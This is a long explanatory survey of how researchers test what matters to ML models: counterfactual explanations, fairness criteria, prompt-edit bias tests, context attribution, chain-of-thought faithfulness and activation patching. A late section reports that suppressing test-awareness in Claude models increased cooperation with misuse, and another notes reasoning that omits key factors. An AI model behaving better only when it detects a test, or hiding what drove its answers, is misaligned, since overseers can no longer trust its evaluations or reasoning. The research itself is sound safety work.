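Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, call a counterfactual globally feasible if it gets the desired decision, is consistent with the causal model of the features and keeps the background features within their possible range. It is locally feasible if it also respects the person's own limits, such as a family that cannot move to another city. They argue that a counterfactual can be likely without being feasible. For example, nobody can follow advice to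 get a master's degree without getting older, even though the advice describes a likely person, since others of the same age have the degree.

For a feature with known causes, their method measures the proposed value's distance from the value those causes predict, not from the original value. If the applicant's rent falls to 700, her income, rent and other spending predict savings of 500. The standard distance is smallest if her savings stay at 300, but the causal distance is smallest if they rise to 500, so rent and savings change together.

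However, the prediction is an average, so it can be wrong for an individual. Suppose the bank has no record of her other spending, and people with her income spend 1,000 on average. The method would predict savings of 300 at the lower rent, although she would save 500. The approach in Galles and Pearl's price example would avoid this mistake by using her current savings to infer that she spends 200 less than average.

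The full causal model is rarely known, so Mahajan and colleagues also offer simpler constraints, such as that age can't fall, and a method that learns from people's judgements of which proposals are feasible. On census income data and simulated data, their methods satisfied the constraints more often than existing methods did. It would be harder to show that real people could act on the proposals.

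### Fairness as a demand for irrelevance

Laws and policies often require that a protected attribute such as race or sex not matter to a decision. Raskutti and colleagues interpret six common fairness criteria as different versions of this requirement. Here A is the protected attribute, Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y is the true outcome, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| Criterion | Kind of irrelevance | Formula |
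|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Marginal | A ⊥ Ŷ |
| Equalised odds | Conditional on the true outcome | A ⊥ Ŷ ∣ Y |
| Equality of opportunity | The same, only for people with a positive outcome | A ⊥ Ŷ ∣ Y = 1 |
| Proxy fairness | Conditional, with A as the outcome | I(Xⱼ; A ∣ X₋ⱼ) = 0 |
| Individual fairness | Local functional | ∂f/∂A = 0 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Causal | P(Ŷ ∣ do(A = a)) is the same for every a |

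Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 30 of 100 in another, and a lender approves exactly those who would repay. This satisfies equalised odds, because in both groups everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does. It violates demographic parity, because the approval rates are 60% and 30%. To approve 45% of each group, the lender would have to reject 15 people in the first group who would repay and approve 15 in the second who would not, which would violate equalised odds. Measuring relevance more accurately can't resolve this conflict, because the two criteria require different approval decisions.

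A model can easily satisfy the functional criterion without changing any of its decisions. If it ignores A but uses a field that always matches A, its derivative with respect to A is zero. The proxy criterion is meant to catch such fields, but as written it misses them when there are two, because each is conditionally irrelevant given the other, like the two income records.

Counterfactual fairness depends on how changing a person's group would change other facts about them. If discrimination at work lowers one group's pay, a model that uses only income treats people in that group differently because of their group, even though group is not an input. A tester who edits only the group field, or swaps a name or gender in a prompt, and leaves income unchanged would find no difference in the output.

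## When does changing a prompt show what mattered to a language model?

To find out whether a patient's gender affects a language model's diagnosis, a tester can change "he" to "she" and "male" to "female" throughout the case description and compare the answers. This method, counterfactual prompting, changes one attribute in a prompt and keeps everything else the same. Researchers use it to look for bias and to check whether a model's stated reasons match what affected its answer.

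In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where it should make no difference to the diagnosis. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. It changed its answer almost as often, on 14.1%, when they instead reworded one sentence of each question without changing its meaning, so the 14.9% alone does not establish gender bias.

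### What an edit to a prompt changes

In the formula 2A + AB, a tester can change A alone. A prompt has no separate variable for gender, so the tester has to change the words that express it. Replacing "male" with "female" also changes which tokens (words and word fragments) the model reads and how common they are. The tester could instead change the patient's name or state the gender outright, and each version might have a different effect.

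Epidemiologists call the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect "treatment variation irrelevance". When it fails, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Yang and colleagues list three remedies: define the edit more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across many versions, or find conditions under which an average effect is still meaningful. They choose the third and ask whether the edit changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size.

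If a deterministic model changes its answer when we replace "male" with "female" in a description of a patient, the word mattered to that answer, even if a paraphrase would also have changed it. But the change doesn't show whether the word mattered because of what it says about the patient. The patient may not care about the reason, since she got different advice than a man with the same symptoms would have, but a developer should, because a remedy for gender bias may not help a model that changes its answer whenever someone rewords a sentence.

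### A made-up example

Suppose a tester has 100 case descriptions, half about men and half about women, and asks a model whether to refer each patient to a specialist. The answer changes in 12 cases when she swaps the gender and in 11 when she paraphrases a sentence instead. (These numbers are invented.)

These counts give her no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. If 5 cases changed under both edits, then 7 changed only under the swap and 6 only under the paraphrase. If the two edits were equally disruptive, the swap would account for at least 7 of those 13 cases half the time.

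But she can't conclude that gender has no effect, because with so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 8 percentage points. She also can't subtract 11 from 12 and attribute one case to gender, because the two edits changed mostly different cases.

The counts also don't show the direction of the changes. Suppose the model referred the man and not the woman in all 12 cases. If gender made no difference, this would be as unlikely as tossing 12 heads in a row, about 1 in 4,000. The model would clearly favour men, even though paraphrasing the prompt changed its answer almost as often.

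If a model samples its answers at random, some will change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model is asked whether to refer a patient and answers "yes" 90% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time. If an edit to the prompt lowers the probability of "yes" to 80%, runs of the original and edited prompts will disagree 26% of the time. These rates are so close that one pair of runs is weak evidence of whether the edit had an effect. A researcher can estimate the two probabilities from repeated runs, but needs about 100 runs of each prompt before a difference of 10 points is twice its standard error. If the researcher can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model, one run of each prompt is enough.

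Running the same two prompts repeatedly only accounts for random variation in the output. However many runs a researcher does, she has still compared just one wording with one other, so she also needs to test paraphrases.

### How many apparent effects survive

Yang and colleagues reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. An earlier study had used it to argue that changes in gender and style influence language models more than they influence clinicians. Two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether they could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as lab tests.

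The four edits were swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. For each edited description, GPT-5.2 also paraphrased the original, aiming to change the same share of tokens as the edit had. The smaller model's answers about managing at home changed in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of tokens, and in 14% of cases when they changed 60%.

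For each edit, the table shows the number of questions, out of three, on which the edit had a significantly larger effect than resampling the unchanged prompt and, by at least one measure, than the paraphrase.

| Edit | More than repeated sampling (8B, 70B) | More than a paraphrase (8B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap gender | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Remove gender | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Add uncertainty | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
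| Add colourful language | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |

Fourteen of the 24 combinations exceeded sampling noise, but only two of those also exceeded the paraphrases. Part of this drop may be due to the two comparisons using different statistics. Yang and colleagues tested each of five measures separately against the paraphrases. Five of these 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Even these five effects may be slightly exaggerated, because some of the colourful rewrites changed more tokens than the paraphrases did.

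The method can detect large effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on these answers.

Smaller effects could still go undetected, because there were only 100 cases and the significance threshold was a strict p < 0.004 to account for the number of tests. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which makes the effect of the targeted edit harder to distinguish. On the exam questions, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. This difference was significant at the usual 5% level, so gender probably did have a small effect of its own there.

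### How the measure changes the result

Yang and colleagues compare several ways to measure a change in output:

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | How often the answer changes | Shifts in probability that leave the answer the same |
| Mutual information and the phi coefficient | How closely the answers before and after the edit agree across the dataset | Effects when nearly all answers are the same |
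| Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence | How far the probabilities move for each prompt | The direction of the shift |
| Regression coefficient | The average shift in a given direction | Shifts in opposite directions that cancel |

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The flip rate is zero because "yes" is still the more likely answer, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.02. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and ranges from 0 to 1. In simulations, the two divergences detected moderate effects far more often than the measures that use only the final answers.

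The choice of measure mattered most in a test on short professional biographies, where the model had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed Qwen3-32B's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. In the regression, however, changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The model was usually so confident that this shift rarely changed its answer, so a tester who only counted changed answers might call it unbiased. If the model gave someone a 50% probability of being a professor, the same shift would lower it to about 38%.

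Direction also matters for their result on DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. They compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. None of the 14 profile changes had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, but the tests measured only the size of the changes, not their direction. A paraphrase that raised the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowered them by 1 in the other half would look just as disruptive, although its average effect would be zero. So the result does not show that the consistent shift toward "yes" was noise.

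A replication of a study that had found racial disparities in GPT-2's recommendations for treating pain found significant differences in five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups. In four of those five, a matching paraphrase also had a significant effect. This is good reason to doubt that race alone explains the differences, but a model can be sensitive to both wording and race.

None of these tests shows whether a model *should* respond to an attribute such as a patient's sex, which is sometimes relevant to a diagnosis. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore separately tests cases where the attribute is relevant. It reports that standard training methods such as reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. Training on matched pairs of prompts reduced these differences without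 lowering overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers when the attribute was relevant.

### Which passages led to an answer

Language models often answer from documents placed in the prompt, such as search results. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem of context attribution, which is to find the passages that led a model to make a particular statement. Those passages may not support the statement. For example, a model may misread a sentence and, as a result, make a false claim that nothing in the documents supports.

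Their method, also called ContextCite, has four steps:

1. Take the response that the model has already written and keep its words fixed.
2. Remove a random subset of the sentences in the documents, then compute the probability that the model would write the same response.
3. Repeat this with other random subsets, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from which sentences were present. Its coefficients are the sentences' attribution scores.

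The fit pushes most coefficients to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter. This is why 32 runs were enough in an example with 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98. A tester can leave a sentence out, so she doesn't need a replacement value as she would for a pixel. Fixing the response also removes sampling noise. But a fall in the response's probability doesn't always mean the model would have reached a different conclusion, because it might have expressed the same one in other words.

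To measure the accuracy of ContextCite's scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the top-ranked sentences and recorded how far the probability of the response fell. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. On three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or outperformed leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and attention weights (which describe how much a model draws on each earlier token). When they planted malicious instructions in the documents, ContextCite ranked the instructions first more than 95% of the time.

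Running the model 32 extra times for every answer takes a lot of compute. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that uses less by predicting the effects of removal from attention weights. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and averaging them gives unreliable attributions. AT2 instead learns how much to rely on each head from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs in total. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as accurate as those from fitting a separate linear model with many removals. Compared with 32 runs per answer, AT2 saves compute overall after roughly 2,000 answers. But it only predicts what a removal would do, so in an important case a tester should still remove the passage and check.

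Neither method comes with a guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove one for leave-one-out effects. They let passages be partly removed, with a weight between 0 and 1, so that the output changes smoothly with the weights. They then assume that the higher-order terms in this function, which include interactions between passages, shrink quickly. Under this assumption, only a limited number of passages can have effects that are hard to estimate. The method removes those one at a time and estimates the rest from derivatives in random directions. For an error proportional to ε, the number of model evaluations grows as

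√log(1/ε) / ε,

however long the context is. They also prove that no method limited to similar evaluations can do better by more than a constant factor.

It is not yet clear how useful this method is in practice. The settings in the proof require about 3,000 exact removals at ε = 0.01, in addition to the random estimates, so the guarantee could only save work on very long contexts. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a small Llama model with 12 passages, only one of which contained the answer. They removed that passage exactly and estimated the effects of the other 11, so the test provides little evidence about cases where several passages matter. They describe the test as a proof of concept and note that removing all 12 passages in turn might have been faster.

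Even exact leave-one-out effects need careful interpretation when passages depend on each other. In an example from *TracLLM* (2025), one text says Alice is taller than Bob and another says Bob is taller than Charlie. The model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie, so removing either one should have a large effect. As with input features, removing one of two redundant passages might have no effect. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable on a small computing budget but less accurate than Shapley values.

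A passage can also be unnecessary because the model learned the same fact in training. If it learned the capital of France, it will probably give the same answer without the passage that names the city. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to separate what comes from the passages from what comes from training. It sets negative scores to zero, divides each score by the total, and credits a passage if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. But if any score is above zero, the largest share is at least 1/k, so the rule credits at least one passage even when every score is tiny. To avoid this, a tester could also require that removing the passage lower the probability of the response by a minimum amount.

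### Do stated reasons match what changed the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a good guide to why a model gave an answer only if it reflects what affected that answer. Researchers test this by changing either the prompt or the reasoning.

A common test adds a hint to the prompt. In the version used by *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the tester records a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then adds a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is picked at random from the options the model did not choose. If the model switches to C, the tester uses a second language model to check whether the first model's reasoning acknowledges the hint, because a keyword search would also count reasoning that mentions the hint without using it.

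The hint test also needs a comparison with harmless edits. Suppose the hint moves 30 of 100 answers to the hinted option, while adding an irrelevant sentence instead changes 12 answers. With four options, a changed answer can move to any of three others, so about 4 of those 12 would land on the hinted option by chance. About 4 of the 30 switches might therefore have happened without the hint, and reasoning that doesn't mention the hint could be accurate in those cases.

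When the hint matters, it can affect the answer through the written reasoning or directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer once we know the reasoning, and necessary if the model uses it to reach the answer. To separate the two paths, the method blocks the model's attention to parts of the text, so that the answer can depend only on the prompt or only on the reasoning.

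A tester can also separate them by resampling. She copies the reasoning that the model wrote with the hint, deletes the hint and has the model continue from the copy many times. Suppose the model originally chose C 10% of the time without the hint and 60% with it. If it still chooses C 50% of the time after the hint is deleted, the copied text carries most of the effect, even if it never mentions a professor. At 15%, most of the effect did not pass through the text. *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples at different points to find out whether a hint changes how the model frames the question, changes how it weighs the evidence later, or slightly changes many steps.

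Other tests edit the model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. The results can be hard to interpret. If a tester replaces a correct sum with a wrong one and the final answer stays right, the model may have ignored that step, or noticed the mistake and corrected it. The inserted mistake may also be something the model would never write. Resampling a step avoids this problem because the model writes the replacement itself. AT2 can also score reasoning steps by predicting how much removing each one would lower the probability of the final response.

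*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that an unmentioned hint isn't always a failure, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look more closely at C and find a sound argument for it. If the model then answers C because of that argument, its reasoning correctly states why, but leaves out what prompted it to look. That may be enough for checking the argument, but not for finding out whether outside opinions sway the model. *Lie to Me* cites work that separates these two aims and finds that models can appear faithful yet remain hard to monitor because they omit key factors.

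A model can also cite a reason that is redundant. Suppose it diagnoses an infection and cites both a fever and a positive blood test. If a tester removes the fever from the prompt, the diagnosis may stay the same because the blood test is enough. An unchanged diagnosis doesn't show that the model invented the reason. To find out whether the fever could have supported the diagnosis, the tester would need a sufficiency test that keeps the fever and removes the blood test.

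## How is relevance tested inside a network?

Editing a prompt can show whether the wording affects the answer, but not which parts of the model produce the effect. A tester can look for those parts by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the numbers the model computes from it.

### Components and features

A transformer turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that list. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a block called an MLP processes each token's list separately. Later layers read the running total, known as the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

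A network's program consists of equations, so a researcher can overwrite any number while the program runs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats each component as a possible mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures how much of an effect passes through a given mediator.

A component can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Zhang and colleagues also include circuits, which are subnetworks. But these units may not match the information a researcher wants to study. Suppose the difference between two neurons' activations is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones. Raising both neurons by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged, but she can change singular to plural by raising one and lowering the other. Such a combination is a direction in the space of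 activations, often called a feature. To find features, researchers may train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

### Patching one activation

Mueller explains activation patching with the prompts "The manager" and "The managers", which a model should continue with "is" and "are". To test one component, a researcher takes these steps:

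1. Run the model on "The managers" and record the component's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and subtract the logit of "is" from the logit of "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the recorded one and let all later components recompute.
4. Compare the new difference between the logits with the one from step 2.

Suppose that subtracting the logit of "is" from the logit of "are" gives −3 for "The manager" and 3 for "The managers". Changing the whole input then has a total effect of 6. If patching one component, so that it alone behaves as if the noun were plural, moves the difference from −3 to −1, that component's indirect effect is 2. The model would still answer "is", so a researcher who looked only at the answer would miss the effect. The difference is also more informative than the logit of "are" alone, which might rise only because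 the patch raised the logits of all verbs.

### Restoring and corrupting

A researcher can also start from a damaged run and try to repair it. Causal tracing, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe and test, does this to locate facts in a model. In their example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then copies one activation from the undamaged run into the noisy one and computes

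tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy).

An effect of 1 means the copied activation fully restores the answer, and 0 means it makes no difference. If copying the activation raised the probability to 0.4, the effect would be 0.43. Researchers usually restore several adjacent layers, such as five or ten, so a large effect shows only that restoring those layers together recovers the answer.

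Corrupting a component in a normal run tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it in a damaged run tests whether it is sufficient. When the two inputs are a matched pair, such as "manager" and "managers", the same patch can serve as either test. Putting the plural activation into the singular run corrupts part of the computation that leads to "is" and restores part of the computation that leads to "are".

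### What replaces an ablated activation

To test how well a model does without a component, a researcher has to replace that component with something. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compare several replacements by the loss each one causes, meaning how far it moves the model's predictions from the original ones.

Suppose a component's activation is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the rest, and the output simply equals the activation. If we replace the activation with zero, the average squared error is 26. If we replace it with its value on a randomly chosen input, the error is 2, and if we replace it with its mean of 5, the error is 1. All three replacements remove everything the component conveyed about the input, so the extra error under zero ablation comes from 0 being far from the component's normal values, not from lost information.

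Li and Janson separate two effects of replacing an activation. Deletion is the loss of the information it carried, and spoofing is the harm from a misleading replacement value. A replacement may make the model treat an input like a different input, or conflict with the other activations in a way that never happened in training. To minimise spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest average task loss, found by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants and can't be lower than the smallest of them.

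One study tested attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". Its reference point was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
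|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over the task's inputs | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | Value on another random input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | Constant with the lowest loss | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | Value on the same sentence with other names | 1 | 88.9% |

For the typical component, about eight-ninths of the loss under zero ablation was avoidable. The correlation of 0.590 means that zero ablation also changed which components looked most important. If it had exaggerated every component's importance by the same factor, the ranking would have stayed the same.

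*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a working circuit needed more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation, probably because zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later components that matter. Mueller considers zero ablation principled only for units that are normally zero, such as sparse autoencoder features.

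Optimal ablation can miss a component the model needs if that component's output is the same for every input in the task. Suppose a component signals that the text is in English. On a task with only English sentences, the best constant to replace its output with is the value it already has, so its measured importance is zero, although the model might fail without it. Mean ablation would miss it too, while zero ablation could reveal it. The choice of method depends on whether the researcher wants to know what distinguishes the task's inputs from each other or everything the model needs to perform the task.

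### Information that is present but unused

Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from a model's activations. As in the earlier example of refusal, a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict people's occupations from short biographies. Deleting words such as "he" and "she" did not hide gender, since a language model trained on the edited texts could still predict it with over 90% accuracy. To see how gender and occupation overlap, they split the last layer's activations into 20 directions, perturbed each one, and measured the effect on an occupation classifier and a gender classifier. Some directions mattered a great deal for gender but little for occupation, so removing them could hide gender with only a small loss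 of accuracy.

The gender classifier in this experiment is a probe that the researchers added. They needed both measurements because a direction that matters to the probe may not matter to the occupation model. It is safer to infer that the model doesn't use gender when gender can't be predicted from the activations, because if no classifier at all could predict it, nothing computed from them could depend on it. But a failed probe shows only that this kind of probe can't find the information, and Jourdan and colleagues point out that non-linear classifiers can often recover what linear ones miss.

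### Activations the model never produces

Patching can also mislead when it creates a combination of activations that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found that three common methods all moved real models' activations away from their natural distribution.

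Changing a network's internal activations to values that don't occur naturally can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it can switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one small example, four numbers feed three units, and the network outputs class A if the units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. The third unit switches on only when the first two numbers add up to more than the last two, which never happens naturally. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

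| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, so it does not show how the network normally recognises A. Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. The first patch then fails, as it should, but so does the second, which worked through a unit that the network does use for A. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in both cases, and its total is zero. The network does not necessarily treat a mixture of two natural activations as it treats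 the activations themselves.

Their main remedy applies to distributed alignment search, a method that searches for a direction that produces the desired answers when patched. They add a penalty for patched activations that lie far from the average of natural activations with the values the patch is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. They acknowledge that the penalty reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

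Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well distance from natural activations identifies patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every unpatched test prompt. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them. The tasks were choosing between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she". On the pronoun task, patches that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, by two common distance measures. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small change in activations alter the model's choice, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

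Another proposed test looks at later layers instead. It reruns the patched model while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. When the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, the test ranked a patch that succeeded through the wrong mechanism above one that succeeded through the right mechanism 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models. A version that also considers combinations did better in most of these cases.

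Searching for a direction makes the problem worse, because the search can find the hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways could push neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the successes from distributed alignment search relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carried the real signal, most of its remaining successes were false even with the penalty.

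Planted pathways show that patching can succeed through a wrong mechanism, but not how often this happens in unmodified models. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard patching methods relied on out-of-range activity. The exception was a restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task did, though it is not known whether these involve wrong mechanisms. The low figure doesn't rule out wrong mechanisms that keep every neuron in range. In a control experiment, the same check detected at least 80% of the wrong-mechanism successes that relied on out-of-range activity, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in range.

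### Is a relevant component the right place to edit?

Causal tracing is meant to show where a model stores a fact. Hase and colleagues tested whether that is also the place to change the fact, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They edited the facts with ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one MLP layer to make the model give a new, false answer. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible.

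At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). Across layers, layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need care because edits achieved more than 96% of the possible increase on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods and measures of success. The high success rate also supports their main point, because ROME could override a fact at layers where tracing found little sign of it. Tracing is meant to find where the model normally carries a fact, but an edit only has to be made somewhere from which a new signal can reach the output.

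They then made the two tasks more alike by editing the model to give the correct answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing results were now related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

Later results are mixed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the method of localisation matters, because some components retrieve a fact and others put it into the required form of answer. Editing the components that form the answer may suppress the fact in one format but leave it available in another. Editing where the fact enters the computation was more robust. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well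 at many layers where tracing effects were low.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared changing all of a model's layers with changing only those that causal tests had identified, when training AI agents on people's corrections of their mistakes. In a Qwen model, changing all layers required 15 million trainable parameters, while changing only the identified layers required 3.3 million. The results varied between cases, and the paper calls localised editing "neither miracle nor mirage". *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) instead chose where to edit by comparing the results of training at different positions, and outperformed earlier editing methods. For someone who only wants a successful edit, comparing training results is a safer guide than causal tests.

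Localisation may be more useful when there are few examples to train on. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) edited a small part of a model's weights that affects emoticons. The edit changed the output as intended but also had side effects, and the paper calls the investigation very preliminary.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Developers have used interventions on internal features to check their own safety tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the results are poor evidence of how it will behave in use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 contained enough information to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of being tested had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

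Researchers can measure the effect of such a feature by suppressing it and repeating the test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found relevant directions by using sparse autoencoders and by contrasting prompts that described a scenario as fictional or real. They could then steer activations along these directions to make the model mention less often that it was being tested.

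Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a similar experiment, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing these representations modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the model's deployer. Results on other tests changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model might be more likely to assist misuse in practice than its evaluations suggested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same pattern, with more cooperation with misuse but little change in deception or power-seeking.

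Anthropic also offers a more benign explanation, that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects attempted misuse. The model would then do the same in real use, and the original results would stand. The intervention might also have weakened refusals simply by putting the model in an unnatural state. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated directions equally strongly and seeing whether cooperation with misuse rises as much. According to Zvi, steering reduced what the model said about being tested more than it reduced unspoken awareness, so the experiment may instead underestimate how differently the model would behave if it did not recognise the test at all.

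## What do tests that change one thing at a time miss?

Most of the tests described so far change one entity and leave the others alone. Such a test can miss both causes of an output when either is enough to produce it. Suppose a model outputs 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 if both are 0, and both are currently 1. Changing one input alone has no effect because the other keeps the output at 1, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's earlier example. The output changes only if we change both. If we tested each input separately, we would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends only on them.

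This is overdetermination, where several causes are present and each alone would be enough to produce the effect. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed different ways to deal with it, and these lead to different conclusions about A and B.

### Did A cause the output?

The tester above used Lewis's test of causal dependence, which lawyers call the but-for test. By this test neither input is a cause.

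Under Galles and Pearl's deterministic definition, both inputs are relevant because the definition also covers the case where we hold the other input at 0. But the definition describes the model as a whole, so A would still count as relevant if A were 0 and B were 1, when A did nothing to produce the output.

To explain a particular output, we need a definition of actual causation, which concerns events that really happened. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential one in 2001, in *Causes and Explanations*. By their definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

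1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. We can fix some other variables, possibly at values they did not really have, so that changing X prevents the outcome. With those variables fixed and X kept at x, the outcome must still occur, even if we also fix any of the remaining variables at their original values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In our example we can fix B at 0. The output then equals A, so A=1 is a cause. By the same argument, B=1 is a cause too.

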